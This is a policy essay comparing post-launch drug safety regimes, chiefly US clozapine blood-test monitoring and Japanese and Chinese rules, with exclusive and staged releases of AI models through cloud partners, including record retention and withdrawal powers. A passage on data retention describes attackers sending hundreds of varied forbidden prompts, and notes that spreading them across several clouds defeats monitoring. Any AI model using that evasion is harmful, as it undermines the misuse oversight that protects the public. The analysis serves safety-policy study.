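The observation period appears to be gone. Neither CMS nor *Streamlined and Sponsor-Friendly* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, mentions it among the protections now available. This omission is good evidence, but not proof, that the State Council repealed it. The conditions attached to exclusivity have also changed. A company with exclusive rights to a rare-disease drug can lose them if it fails to maintain supply, but Arnold & Porter describe no equivalent condition about safety monitoring.

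China now places safety duties on drug sellers in general. Bernaus and Bournissen note that a company must report a death possibly caused by its drug within 24 hours, the shortest deadline among the five regulators. Yicai's *China Gives Conditionally Approved New Drugs Four Years to Complete Trials* reports that since April 2026, makers of drugs approved early on limited evidence have had four years to finish confirmatory studies, in principle with at most one extension. A company that misses the deadline risks losing the right to sell the drug.

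### How long drug harms take to appear

Downing and colleagues (2017), in the medical journal *JAMA*, followed until February 2017 all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, to measure how late their dangers came to light. The FDA later took at least one serious safety step for 32% of them (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 steps were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 public safety notices and three withdrawals.

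The median time from approval to the first step was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's report on the study for the news service ecancer. A six-month period would have ended long before most of these discoveries. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study of boxed warnings, also published in *JAMA*, in which half of the new warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

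Cancer drugs approved early on limited evidence show problems sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 later had a safety action. This share is higher than Downing's partly because the study also counts ordinary new label warnings. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and about a quarter of first actions came within 1.3 years. So at most nine of the 36 drugs, and probably fewer, had a safety action within six months.

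These delays overstate how long it takes to notice a problem, since the FDA has to gather evidence and decide before it acts. They also reflect which harms earlier testing had already caught. Most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's report on Downing's study. Common harms that develop quickly tend to appear in those trials, so the harms that emerge years later are disproportionately rare or slow to develop.

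Rare harms could show up much faster with an AI model than with a drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug daily for six months, they produce about 550,000 patient-days. In the same time, the partner with 20,000 customers in the earlier example produced 630,000 user-days, and the one with 100 million customers would produce about 3 billion. But a six-month exclusive period is too short to reveal harm that takes years to develop in each person, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, however many customers the partner has.

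Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA approved close to its legal deadline had more safety actions after approval. Reviewers may have been less careful in order to finish on time, or the difficult cases may have taken longest to review. If reviewers were less careful, that would be a reason to worry about AI contracts that fix the date of general release in advance.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

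The Japanese evidence can't show how much exclusivity itself contributes to safety. A drug gets early vigilance because it is new, and surveillance of every patient when there is little evidence about it. Both happen while there are no generics, so researchers can't compare these drugs with similar ones that were monitored but not exclusive. Exclusivity probably helps to pay for the monitoring, and having one seller makes it easier to keep a complete list of patients. But the legal duties and the agency that enforces them seem to matter more.

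In Japan, the drug company collects the evidence, and the regulator, the PMDA, decides how it affects the drug's approval. In an exclusive AI deal, the duties are usually set by a contract between two companies that both gain from a wide release. The American market for clozapine, an antipsychotic, was closer to an exclusive AI deal because one company controlled both the drug's sale and its monitoring.

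A Chinese company that doesn't complete its confirmatory studies may have to stop selling the drug, whereas an AI contract with a fixed date for general release allows the company to release the model to everyone on that date even if the evidence about it is incomplete.

New drugs must go through trials before sale, but AI models usually don't, so a new model may still have common, obvious faults. Many of these could show up within weeks of exclusive use, which makes six months more useful for AI than the drug figures suggest. The first customers therefore also face risks that trials mostly spare a drug's first buyers.

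AI's clearest advantage over drugs is that developers can correct faults faster. Eisai had to reach doctors through leaflets, websites and letters, and then rely on them to change what they prescribed. A developer that hosts its own model can alter or withdraw it for every user at once, within hours. This limits only the harm that occurs after someone has recognised the fault.

Harm may be harder to recognize with AI than with drugs. A patient usually goes back to a doctor who knows what the patient is taking and can connect a symptom with it, but most chatbot users have no such observer. An AI partner starts with a record of every use, which Japanese drug companies have to build through thousands of hospital visits. However, the partner's record contains what the model wrote and seldom what happened to the user afterwards.

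Frequent changes also make the evidence go out of date. Iguratimod was the same molecule in 2013 as in 2012, so each month of data added to the last. If a developer updates its model in the fourth month of an exclusive period, the data from the first three months describe an earlier version. Japan handles a similar problem by restarting a drug's re-examination period when the regulator approves a new use during it. The same rule might postpone general release indefinitely for an AI model that changes every few months, unless it covered only major updates.

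## Clozapine in the United States, where one company controlled both sale and monitoring

In 1990 the Swiss drug company Sandoz began selling the antipsychotic clozapine in the United States, but only to patients who also bought weekly blood tests from a contractor it had chosen. Sandoz said the arrangement protected patients, while critics said it was a way to keep competitors out. The contractor's exclusive position lasted about 16 months, but the blood tests remained compulsory for another 34 years. The case is therefore some evidence on whether monitoring needs an exclusive deal.

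### A drug that needed blood tests

Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In a trial of 268 such patients, 30% responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on an older drug (cited in Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998, *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality*). But clozapine can also cause agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Doctors diagnose it when the neutrophil count falls below 500 per cubic millimetre of blood. Some patients have no symptoms at first but can later die of an infection.

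Clozapine went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. In 1975 Finnish authorities reported eight cases of agranulocytosis among about 2,000 patients. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* (Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues, 2022) gives a more complete count of ten cases among about 3,000 patients, seven of them fatal. The drug disappeared from almost every market, and the FDA halted even preliminary American tests, according to Time's *Awakenings*.

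Researchers who reviewed cases from the 1970s found that up to half of the patients died when doctors discovered agranulocytosis only after an infection had begun. None died when a blood test revealed it earlier and they stopped taking the drug at once. In 1989 the FDA approved clozapine for patients whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that the company supplied it only to those who had weekly blood tests.

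### The case for a single system

Sandoz met this condition with the Clozaril Patient Management System, named after its brand of clozapine. Caremark, a subsidiary of the medical company Baxter, drew patients' blood and delivered the drug, and Roche Biomedical Laboratories tested the samples. Under a rule known as "no blood, no drug", patients received one week's tablets at a time and had to give blood before getting more.

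The manufacturer also kept a central register of patients and, as in Japan's surveillance of every patient, nobody could start the drug without being on it. Doctors had to check the register first, because a patient who had recovered from agranulocytosis could develop it again, usually faster and more severely. This prevented a patient who moved to another state from restarting clozapine with a doctor who didn't know about the earlier episode. In the first five years, the check stopped 28 patients from getting the drug, according to *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths*, although 15 of them could start after a review of further data.

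The best argument for mandatory testing was that voluntary testing had failed. In the 1970s, before doctors understood the value of close monitoring, they did an estimated 30 to 45% of the blood counts that were due. Sandoz released each patient's tablets for the next week only after a blood test, so the test could not be forgotten. Because it used a single contractor, it also had only one procedure to supervise.

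Economic theory suggests that a sole supplier is easier to blame for harm, but the prospect of liability also gave Sandoz a further reason to exclude others from monitoring. When the Veterans Affairs Department asked to test its own patients, Sandoz insisted that the department also accept liability for any harm the drug caused, and the department broke off the talks in July 1990.

### Price and the patients left out

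The drug and the tests together cost $172 a week, or $8,944 a year, regardless of dose. Time's *Medicine Way Out of Reach* reported a price of about $1,300 a year in European countries, where the tests were not compulsory. Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, would not pay in most states. Carl Salzman, a psychiatrist at Harvard, called Sandoz's conduct "monopolistic" and argued that hospitals and clinics could do the same tests for much less.

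According to Sandoz figures reported by the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, about 7,000 patients had taken clozapine by December 1990, out of some 200,000 whom other drugs had not helped. The system's price kept out most of those who might have benefited, although there was no formal cap on the number of patients.

Pink Sheet reported that pharmacists objected that a separate delivery service fragmented patients' care, and that one of their associations proposed its own monitoring system, with training for participating pharmacists. Under Sandoz's contracts, pharmacists could not take part. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, Caremark had a 15-year contract and Roche had an exclusive ten-year contract. Neither could monitor patients who took another company's clozapine, and Caremark had also agreed not to provide services for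 any competing antipsychotic.

Sandoz's exclusive right to sell clozapine was due to end in 1994. Pink Sheet reported that the FTC alleged Sandoz had designed the system partly to deter generic makers from entering the market after that date. A generic maker would have had to offer weekly blood tests without the two companies with the most experience of them. No court ever ruled on this allegation, but both contracts extended years past 1994, which is hard to explain by safety alone.

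### How the exclusive arrangement ended

Sandoz had presented its system as a requirement for FDA approval. Citeline's *Sandoz' CPMS Patient Management System Must Be Deleted from Clozaril Label* describes a letter of 13 July 1990 in which the FDA corrected this. The agency had approved the drug on the understanding that each delivery would depend on a blood test, but had not approved a particular company to do the testing. It asked Sandoz to replace the system's name on the drug's label with a reference to any distribution system that ensured a weekly test before the next supply.

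On 17 December Sandoz announced that it had settled the new wording with the FDA and that other distributors could develop their own systems. It insisted that the weekly tests would stay. The next day 22 states sued Sandoz, accusing it of "tying", which means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also buys another. The lawsuit cited an internal document that put the cost of the drug itself at $500 a year, about 5% of what patients paid. Sandoz replied that it made no profit from the monitoring system.

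The states asked the court to stop Sandoz from tying the sale of clozapine to other services, and to make it license other manufacturers. New Jersey's attorney general went further, speaking of the "elimination altogether of the monitoring system". The attorney general may have meant only Sandoz's system, but the remark shows how an unpopular exclusive deal can discredit the safety measures attached to it.

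Sandoz opened distribution in May 1991. The FTC's order became final in July 1992 and barred Sandoz from requiring clozapine buyers to purchase anything else from it. The order also required Sandoz to give other manufacturers, on reasonable terms, information about patients who had reacted badly to the drug, and not to withhold information unreasonably from researchers. Without the patient information, a generic maker might have sold clozapine to people who had already had a life-threatening reaction to it. An AI partner's incident records would be similarly useful to the companies that receive the model at general release.

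In September 1992 Sandoz and Caremark settled the states' lawsuit for $20 million without admitting liability. Citeline's *Sandoz and Caremark Settle Clozaril Antitrust Case with $20 Mil. Fund* reports that buyers could recover $38 of each $172 they had paid. Sandoz also agreed not to tie its sales in this way for ten years, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) case record.

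More patients then received the drug. About 10,000 had used it during the exclusive arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Maker Sets Up Suit Settlement Fund*, and Sandoz counted 28,000 current patients in June 1992. Use of a new and effective drug would probably have grown anyway. Opening the monitoring to other providers lowered the price, but clozapine without the tests still cost $4,160 a year, more than eight times the cost in the document the states had cited, because Sandoz remained the only seller. By 1992, California had treated 1,300 of its 60,000 potentially eligible patients, and Minnesota 1,000 of 4,300.

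### Did monitoring prevent deaths?

Between February 1990 and December 1994, 99,502 registered patients took clozapine. Of these, 382 (0.38%) developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it. Honigfeld and colleagues would have expected 995 cases and up to 149 deaths without the register, and conclude that it greatly reduced both.

The comparison depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that without the register 1% of patients would have developed agranulocytosis, which is at the lower end of earlier estimates. The second is the death rate among those patients. Honigfeld and colleagues say they took a rate of about 20% from an antidepressant with the same side effect, but their 149 expected deaths are only 15% of the 995 expected cases. They also had an interest in the result, because the manufacturer employed most of them and paid for the work. Honigfeld had helped to develop clozapine and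 later ran its American marketing.

The assumed 1% now looks doubtful. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* (Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, 2025), a statement by European psychiatrists and pharmacologists, cites an analysis of 108 studies with 448,647 patients, which found that agranulocytosis was equally common in studies done before and after monitoring began in 1990. The Finnish rate in the 1970s, 0.33%, was also close to the rate in the American register. Mijovic and MacCabe (2020), in *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, still credit monitoring with making the condition rarer, but their evidence includes the register's own comparison.

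Monitoring can save lives even if it does not lower the rate of agranulocytosis, because the condition develops quickly but takes longer to kill. Taylor and colleagues examined nine life-threatening episodes at a London hospital group. The neutrophil count fell from above 2,000 to below 500 in an average of 8.4 days, and in five of the nine episodes it took a week or less. A patient could have a normal result one Monday and agranulocytosis the next. The weekly test comes too late to prevent such a case, but it often catches it before a serious infection develops. The doctor can then stop the drug and give antibiotics if necessary, and the patient usually recovers within two to three and a half weeks.

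Honigfeld and colleagues assumed a slower decline, often over several weeks, which would let doctors stop the drug in time to prevent some cases. Nine episodes are too few to settle the question, but in an earlier study of 38 patients the decline also took about a week on average.

If the register did not change the number of cases, its benefit depends on how many of the 382 patients would have died without it. The table applies several death rates to those 382 patients.

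| Source of the death rate | Share of cases that are fatal | Deaths among 382 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agranulocytosis caused by any drug, recent estimates | 7–10% | 27–38 |
| Rate implied by the register's expected deaths | 15% | 57 |
| Clozapine cases found after infection, 1970s | up to 50% | up to 191 |
| Finland, 1970s | 70% | 267 |
| American register, 1990–1994 | 3% | 12 |

Every comparison favours the register, but frequent testing makes the death rate look lower than it is. Neutrophil counts sometimes drop briefly and recover without treatment, and weekly tests detect many such episodes that nobody would otherwise notice. Taylor and colleagues found 23 episodes recorded as agranulocytosis, of which only the nine they studied were life-threatening. If the same proportion held in the register, about 150 of its cases were life-threatening. At the lowest death rates in the table, that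 many cases would lead to 10 to 15 deaths, about as many as occurred.

Deaths per patient treated do not have this problem. In Finland about one patient in 430 died, compared with one in 8,300 in the American register. However, Finland attracted attention because so many patients had died there, so its death rate exaggerates the risk of treatment without monitoring. Hospital care has also improved since the 1970s. The weekly tests probably saved lives, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a few to well over a hundred in five years.

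An AI developer that relies on counts of incidents or faults could make the same mistake, either overestimating the model's danger or underestimating the value of monitoring. Close monitoring will uncover more incidents, many of them minor, even if the model has become no more dangerous. It can also be useful when the number of faults stays the same, if it shortens the time between a fault and its correction. The number of people seriously harmed is a better measure, though it is harder to obtain.

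### The same tests without the exclusive contractor

Most of the register's results come from the years after Caremark lost its exclusive position. The exclusive arrangement covered 16 of the 59 months, and about nine tenths of the patients began treatment after it ended. Doctors could then use any laboratory, as long as a registered pharmacist saw a current blood count before handing out the next week's tablets. Compliance with weekly testing was 97% over the whole period, which could not have happened if testing had collapsed when the exclusive arrangement ended.

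Honigfeld and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two periods, so it is impossible to tell whether compliance or the death rate changed slightly. In December 1990, under the exclusive system, Sandoz reported that it had taken 173 of the first 7,000 patients off the drug because of serious side effects and that none had died. But at the register's average death rate, a group of 7,000 patients would have no deaths 43% of the time. The absence of deaths is therefore weak evidence that one contractor was safer than many.

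The manufacturer still ran the register after 1991, and its large staff looked for missing tests and for prescriptions that continued despite low counts. A doctor or pharmacist who repeatedly broke the rules could lose the right to supply clozapine. Sandoz was the only seller until 1994, so it had an interest in paying for this work. The FDA's requirement also applied to the generic versions that followed, and in 2015 the agency combined the separate monitoring systems into a single programme.

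In Britain, three services monitor clozapine patients, but they share a central database of people who should not take the drug again. This keeps the main benefit of a single list while letting several companies do the testing. An AI developer could similarly let each partner monitor its own customers but require all of them to report incidents to a common register. This would help detect faults that cause only one or two complaints at each company.

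### How the FDA ended its programme

The FDA relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. After the register's first five years, the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended testing every two weeks instead of weekly once a patient had taken the drug for six months. In the analysis cited by Verdoux and colleagues, 84% of cases occurred within the first 18 weeks and 89% within the first year.

In November 2024 FDA advisers concluded that doctors should keep testing patients' blood but no longer needed to report the results to a central programme. On 24 February 2025 the agency announced that it no longer expected pharmacies to see a blood count before supplying the drug, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025). It formally ended the programme on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that doctors now understood the danger much better than in 1989 and that the programme could keep patients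 from getting treatment. It still recommends regular blood tests, and the drug's label still carries a prominent warning.

Some doctors think strict rules caused more deaths than they prevented. In *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (2026), de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui-Furukori estimate that treating another 10,000 Americans would prevent about 400 suicides and cause three deaths from agranulocytosis. They assume that 5% of people with schizophrenia eventually die by suicide and that clozapine prevents 80% of those deaths. The 80% figure is probably too high, since patients who can keep up with the treatment may differ from those who cannot. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit, 40 lives, would exceed the 23 deaths per 10,000 patients in Finland before doctors there tested routinely.

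Evidence on less frequent tests is encouraging but limited. *The Safety of 12-Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long-Term Clozapine Patients* reports no agranulocytosis among 1,025 long-term patients over 3,366 patient-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one case per 1,100 patient-years. That is a small risk for these patients, and it took decades of records to establish its size.

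### Safety programmes as a barrier to competitors

A problem like the one the FTC suspected at Sandoz later arose with other drugs. Generic makers need samples of a brand-name drug to compare with their copies. When the FDA required safety programmes for some drugs, several brand-name companies used those programmes as a reason to refuse to supply samples.

According to FDA slides, some companies argued that a safety programme prohibited them from selling samples to generic makers, while others set conditions that generic makers considered difficult or impossible to meet, or barred wholesalers from selling to competitors. The FDA received more than 150 requests for help from generic developers, though not all of these concerned drugs with safety programmes. The law already prohibited companies from using such programmes to block or delay a competitor's approval (Congressional Research Service,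 *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) and Generic Drugs*), but that prohibition was evidently not enough.

Companies can also restrict distribution by private contract. Vyera raised the list price of Daraprim, a decades-old treatment for a dangerous parasitic infection, by more than 4,000%. *Overview of FTC Actions in Pharmaceutical Products and Distribution* (Albert, Monahan and Peay, 2025) recounts the FTC's allegation that Vyera's distribution agreements then kept samples of the drug from generic makers. Vyera and its parent company agreed in 2021 to pay up to $40 million and to sell the drug to potential competitors at list price.

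Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019 to address such refusals. A generic maker can now sue a brand-name company for samples, and the court can order the company to sell them, pay the generic maker's legal fees, and pay a sum large enough to deter further refusals. If the drug has a safety programme, the generic maker can ask the FDA for an authorisation to obtain samples. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counts 60 authorisations and only two denials since the Act. Companies with poor safety plans may never have applied, but the figures suggest that danger was seldom a good reason to refuse samples to a serious competitor.

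An exclusive AI partner could make a similar argument near the end of its term, when it would gain most from an extension. It might claim that only its staff know how to monitor the model, and it would hold most of the records needed to check that claim. The developer can guard against this by setting monitoring requirements at the start that any competent company could meet. The FDA's revised wording for clozapine took this approach, describing the test without specifying who would carry it out.

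### Keeping the duty when exclusivity ends

The FDA had made blood tests a condition of selling clozapine, so they continued after Caremark's exclusive position ended, and any company that took over the work had to meet the same condition. If an AI partner's duty to monitor exists only in its exclusive contract, that duty may expire at general release, when the number of users rises most. To prevent that, the developer would need to include the duty in its terms for every company that sells the model.

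Clozapine was unusually easy to monitor, however. Doctors knew the danger before sales began, any laboratory could count white blood cells, and doctors knew what to do if the count was low. There is no such test for an unanticipated fault in an AI model, and one partner may be much better than another at finding it. That could justify starting with the most capable partner, but only if the developer chose it for its skill at monitoring rather than the size of its bid.

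## What cloud contracts say about who goes first, who sees the records and who can stop

Cloud companies rent out computing power and often sell access to other companies' models. They and AI developers keep most of their contracts confidential, whereas the rules for monitoring clozapine were public. Even so, company announcements, technical documentation and two government inquiries reveal a good deal about who gets a model first, who holds the records of its use and who can withdraw it.

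### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2025

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing power, but said that building a product to raise it "would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). Instead it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner".

Less than a year later, in June 2020, OpenAI released a product, its API. This was three months before it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, so some outside software companies could use the model before Microsoft had its licence. The licence let Microsoft put GPT-3 into its own products. OpenAI's API also ran on Azure, as Microsoft pointed out, but OpenAI operated it and dealt directly with its customers, so it did not have to rely on Microsoft to find out how they used the model.

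The licence later grew. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, a March 2025 decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions. One concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described in 2019 as a system able to master more fields than any one human. Microsoft's exclusivity kept out other sellers but not OpenAI, because both companies could sell products based on the technology, subject to restrictions that the published decision leaves out.

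In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its position as OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning a chance to supply it before anyone else could. That right ended in October 2025, when the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to the technology, and Azure would keep its exclusive position for the API, until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

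The panel protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, which would have benefited OpenAI by ending Microsoft's exclusivity. The panel resembled the independent committee that monitors a clinical trial, but OpenAI announced no role for it in deciding whether a model was safe to release.

The October agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, and added models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not define the guardrails or name anyone to judge them. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models intended only for internal use, until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft may therefore have had access to some models well before any launch, although the announcement does not cover what Microsoft could do with them.

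### Amazon's deal and the end of exclusivity

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. Under the deal, AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute the Frontier platform, and Amazon would get customised models for its consumer products. The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" and offer it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several developers. A stateful system remembers earlier work, which is useful for agents on long projects, whereas a stateless API handles every request separately, so the customer's software has to resend the background each time.

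The distinction mattered because Microsoft still had exclusive rights. In a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure remained the only host for stateless APIs, even for requests that resulted from the Amazon deal. Frontier would also continue to run on Azure, although AWS would sell it.

Three companies would therefore share responsibility for one product. If a Frontier agent made an expensive mistake, the customer might complain to Amazon, but the records would be on Microsoft's computers and only OpenAI could correct the model. Exclusive distribution does not make it easy to find out who is at fault when the seller neither builds nor hosts the product.

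Microsoft's exclusivity may also have given OpenAI and Amazon a reason to develop agents sooner, though many businesses wanted agents anyway. A clause reserved ordinary stateless APIs for Microsoft, so the other two could not offer one on Amazon's computers, but they could offer agents with a memory. These agents work across a company's software and have more powers than a chatbot, so they expose each user to more risk.

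Microsoft complained about OpenAI's deal with Amazon but did not sue (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). OpenAI had also been using Google's cloud under a deal made in the summer of 2025. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Microsoft still has a licence until 2032, but other companies can now get one too.

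Microsoft also has the right to have OpenAI's products released first on Azure unless, in OpenAI's words, it "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Foley and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* both write "or" instead of "and". If "or" is right, OpenAI can launch elsewhere as soon as Azure proves unable to run a product, but if "and" is right, Microsoft could delay the launch on every cloud by saying that it intends to support the product later. In both cases the delay would depend on Azure's technical readiness, not on whether the product was safe.

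OpenAI also did not announce how long Azure's lead must last, so it may be too short for anyone to learn anything from it. None of the announcements from 2019 to 2026 links a change in Microsoft's exclusivity to what people had learned from using the models. The exclusivity seems to have narrowed because OpenAI wanted more computing power and customers than one cloud could provide.

### When the developer may not go first

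In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on confidential documents but omits most details that would identify a company.

In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API, and could not release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers.

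Such a parity clause rules out one of the more useful kinds of staged rollout, in which a developer starts with a few thousand users of its own API, reads the records and corrects the problems it finds before giving the model to a cloud company. With parity, the cloud company's customers get the model on the first day, and the developer may be unable to see what happens to them. The two companies could still agree to cap both launches, but the developer can't impose a cautious start alone. If parity also covers updates, it has one clear safety benefit, because corrections reach the partner's customers as soon as they reach the developer's.

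The FTC also reports that cloud companies got access to the technical specifications of developers' leading models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used the developer's own API and how its revenue changed from week to week. Knowing how a developer tests its models could help a partner monitor them. Weekly revenue figures are more useful for planning data centres or for building a competing product, which the FTC raises as a risk.

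Cloud companies that invest in developers also have several reasons to want the developers' models used early and widely. By the time of the report, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's, and some of that money can pay for answering customers' requests. If Anthropic delayed a popular model, Amazon and Google could lose money as shareholders, as hosts and as sellers.

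Amazon and Google do not seem to have gained a period of exclusive access to Anthropic's recent models by investing in the company. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models that need extra safeguards, lists three versions of Claude Fable as available on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The FTC did find exclusive or preferential terms in some partnerships but withheld the names, so Amazon or Google may have had such terms with Anthropic in 2024.

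### Who holds the records

A developer that runs its own service receives every prompt and answer. When a cloud company runs the model, those records usually stay with the cloud company, but the rules vary even between models on the same cloud.

| How the customer gets the model | Where prompts and answers are kept | Who may read flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Azure, for human review, unless the customer has an exemption | Microsoft employees |
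| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Not kept | Nobody |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |

Microsoft says in its documentation that prompts and answers on Azure are "NOT available to OpenAI". Azure runs the models separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Software checks each request and answer for harmful content and looks for suspicious patterns. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's requests for review, usually by another AI model first. Microsoft employees can also read flagged requests if a manager approves. Some customers can get an exemption from storage and human review, which leaves only the automated checks.

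These checks are meant to catch customers who break Microsoft's rules. A polite but wrong answer about a medicine's dose breaks no rule, so the software would probably not flag it. Microsoft may therefore learn little about harm to honest users, even though it has the records. Customers can report problems, but the documented channels lead to Microsoft, and the documentation does not commit Microsoft to passing the reports on to OpenAI.

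The cost of this separation can be large. Suppose a fault occurs once per million user-days, people recognise 1% of cases, and the model has 20 million daily users through a partner and 5 million through the developer's own API. The fault then harms 25 people a day. If the developer hears of every recognised case, it hears of the first after four days on average, when about 100 people have been harmed. If it hears only of cases among its own users, the average wait is 20 days and the number harmed is

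1 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 500.

The partner would usually find out sooner, after about five days. It could add a filter to its own products, but the developer's customers would remain at risk until somebody told the developer.

Cloud companies also sell separation between customers and model developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, and does not pass on what customers write. Chris Farris, a security researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), argued that Bedrock's neutral position between the two was the entire value of the service.

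Anthropic broke with that practice when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Businesses could use the model on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and allowed people to review them. AWS warned them that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Security teams at those businesses had no advance notice, according to InfoQ, and one German user called the condition a "deal breaker".

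The condition exists because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A spying or extortion campaign may also consist of requests that each look harmless. To detect either, someone has to store the requests and examine them together.

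By November 2026 Anthropic and AWS had reached a compromise. AWS now keeps the data for up to 30 days and carries out the human review that Anthropic requires, but shares none of the data with Anthropic (AWS's *Data retention* sets out the rules). Bedrock automatically rejects requests to Fable models from any account whose settings do not allow review, much as Sandoz withheld clozapine from patients who had not had a blood test. The compromise also resembles the FDA's revised label for clozapine, because Anthropic requires monitoring but lets another company do it.

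Anthropic applies the same 30-day rule on every cloud that sells these models, so the duty to monitor does not depend on one partner's contract and would not end at general release. But AWS keeps the data from Bedrock, Google keeps the data from its service, and Anthropic keeps the data from its own platform. If an attacker spread 300 versions of a prompt evenly across the three, each company would have only 100, and none could see the whole pattern. With one exclusive partner, there would be at most two sets of records to combine.

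Competition has already weakened the rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic relaxed it for business customers when it launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the end of August 2026, after many had objected and OpenAI had begun to offer its models without storing data. Eligible businesses can now use Fable models internally without any data storage. Anthropic calls this a temporary step towards a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Its automatic filters still check every request, and it can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses the models. But filters that judge one request at a time are weakest against the attacks that led Anthropic to require storage.

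This is only one case, and customers had legitimate reasons to object, since hospitals and banks are legally required to protect data. But the case suggests that competitive pressure can reduce monitoring after launch as well as testing before it. An exclusive partner would face less of this pressure from other sellers of the same model, though its customers could still switch to another developer's model.

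### Who can stop a model

A cloud company can stop individual customers from using a model. If Azure's automated checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the customer's account, or ask a customer who is exempt from human review to accept it. The developer and the cloud company normally have to act together to withdraw a model from everyone.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic cited an export control directive from the US government. Other Claude models stayed available. By November, Anthropic was again listing Fable 5 as generally available on Bedrock.

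The episode shows that a developer can get a model withdrawn from a partner's cloud soon after launch. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the developer only suspected a fault. AWS could hardly have kept selling a model against a government order, but a partner that had paid for six months of exclusivity might want proof of the fault before giving up any of that time.

AWS had also been opening Fable 5 to customers gradually, with each account's timing depending on its Bedrock usage. That limits exposure in the first days, but it is a staged rollout only if somebody is prepared to stop between steps. AWS told customers without access that they would get it soon and did not mention any finding that would change this.

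Microsoft may be harder to stop than AWS because it has more extensive rights. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The October 2025 agreement preserved Microsoft's rights to the code needed to run OpenAI's models and to their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. With both, Microsoft could technically keep offering a model that OpenAI had withdrawn from its own products. It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI could forbid this.

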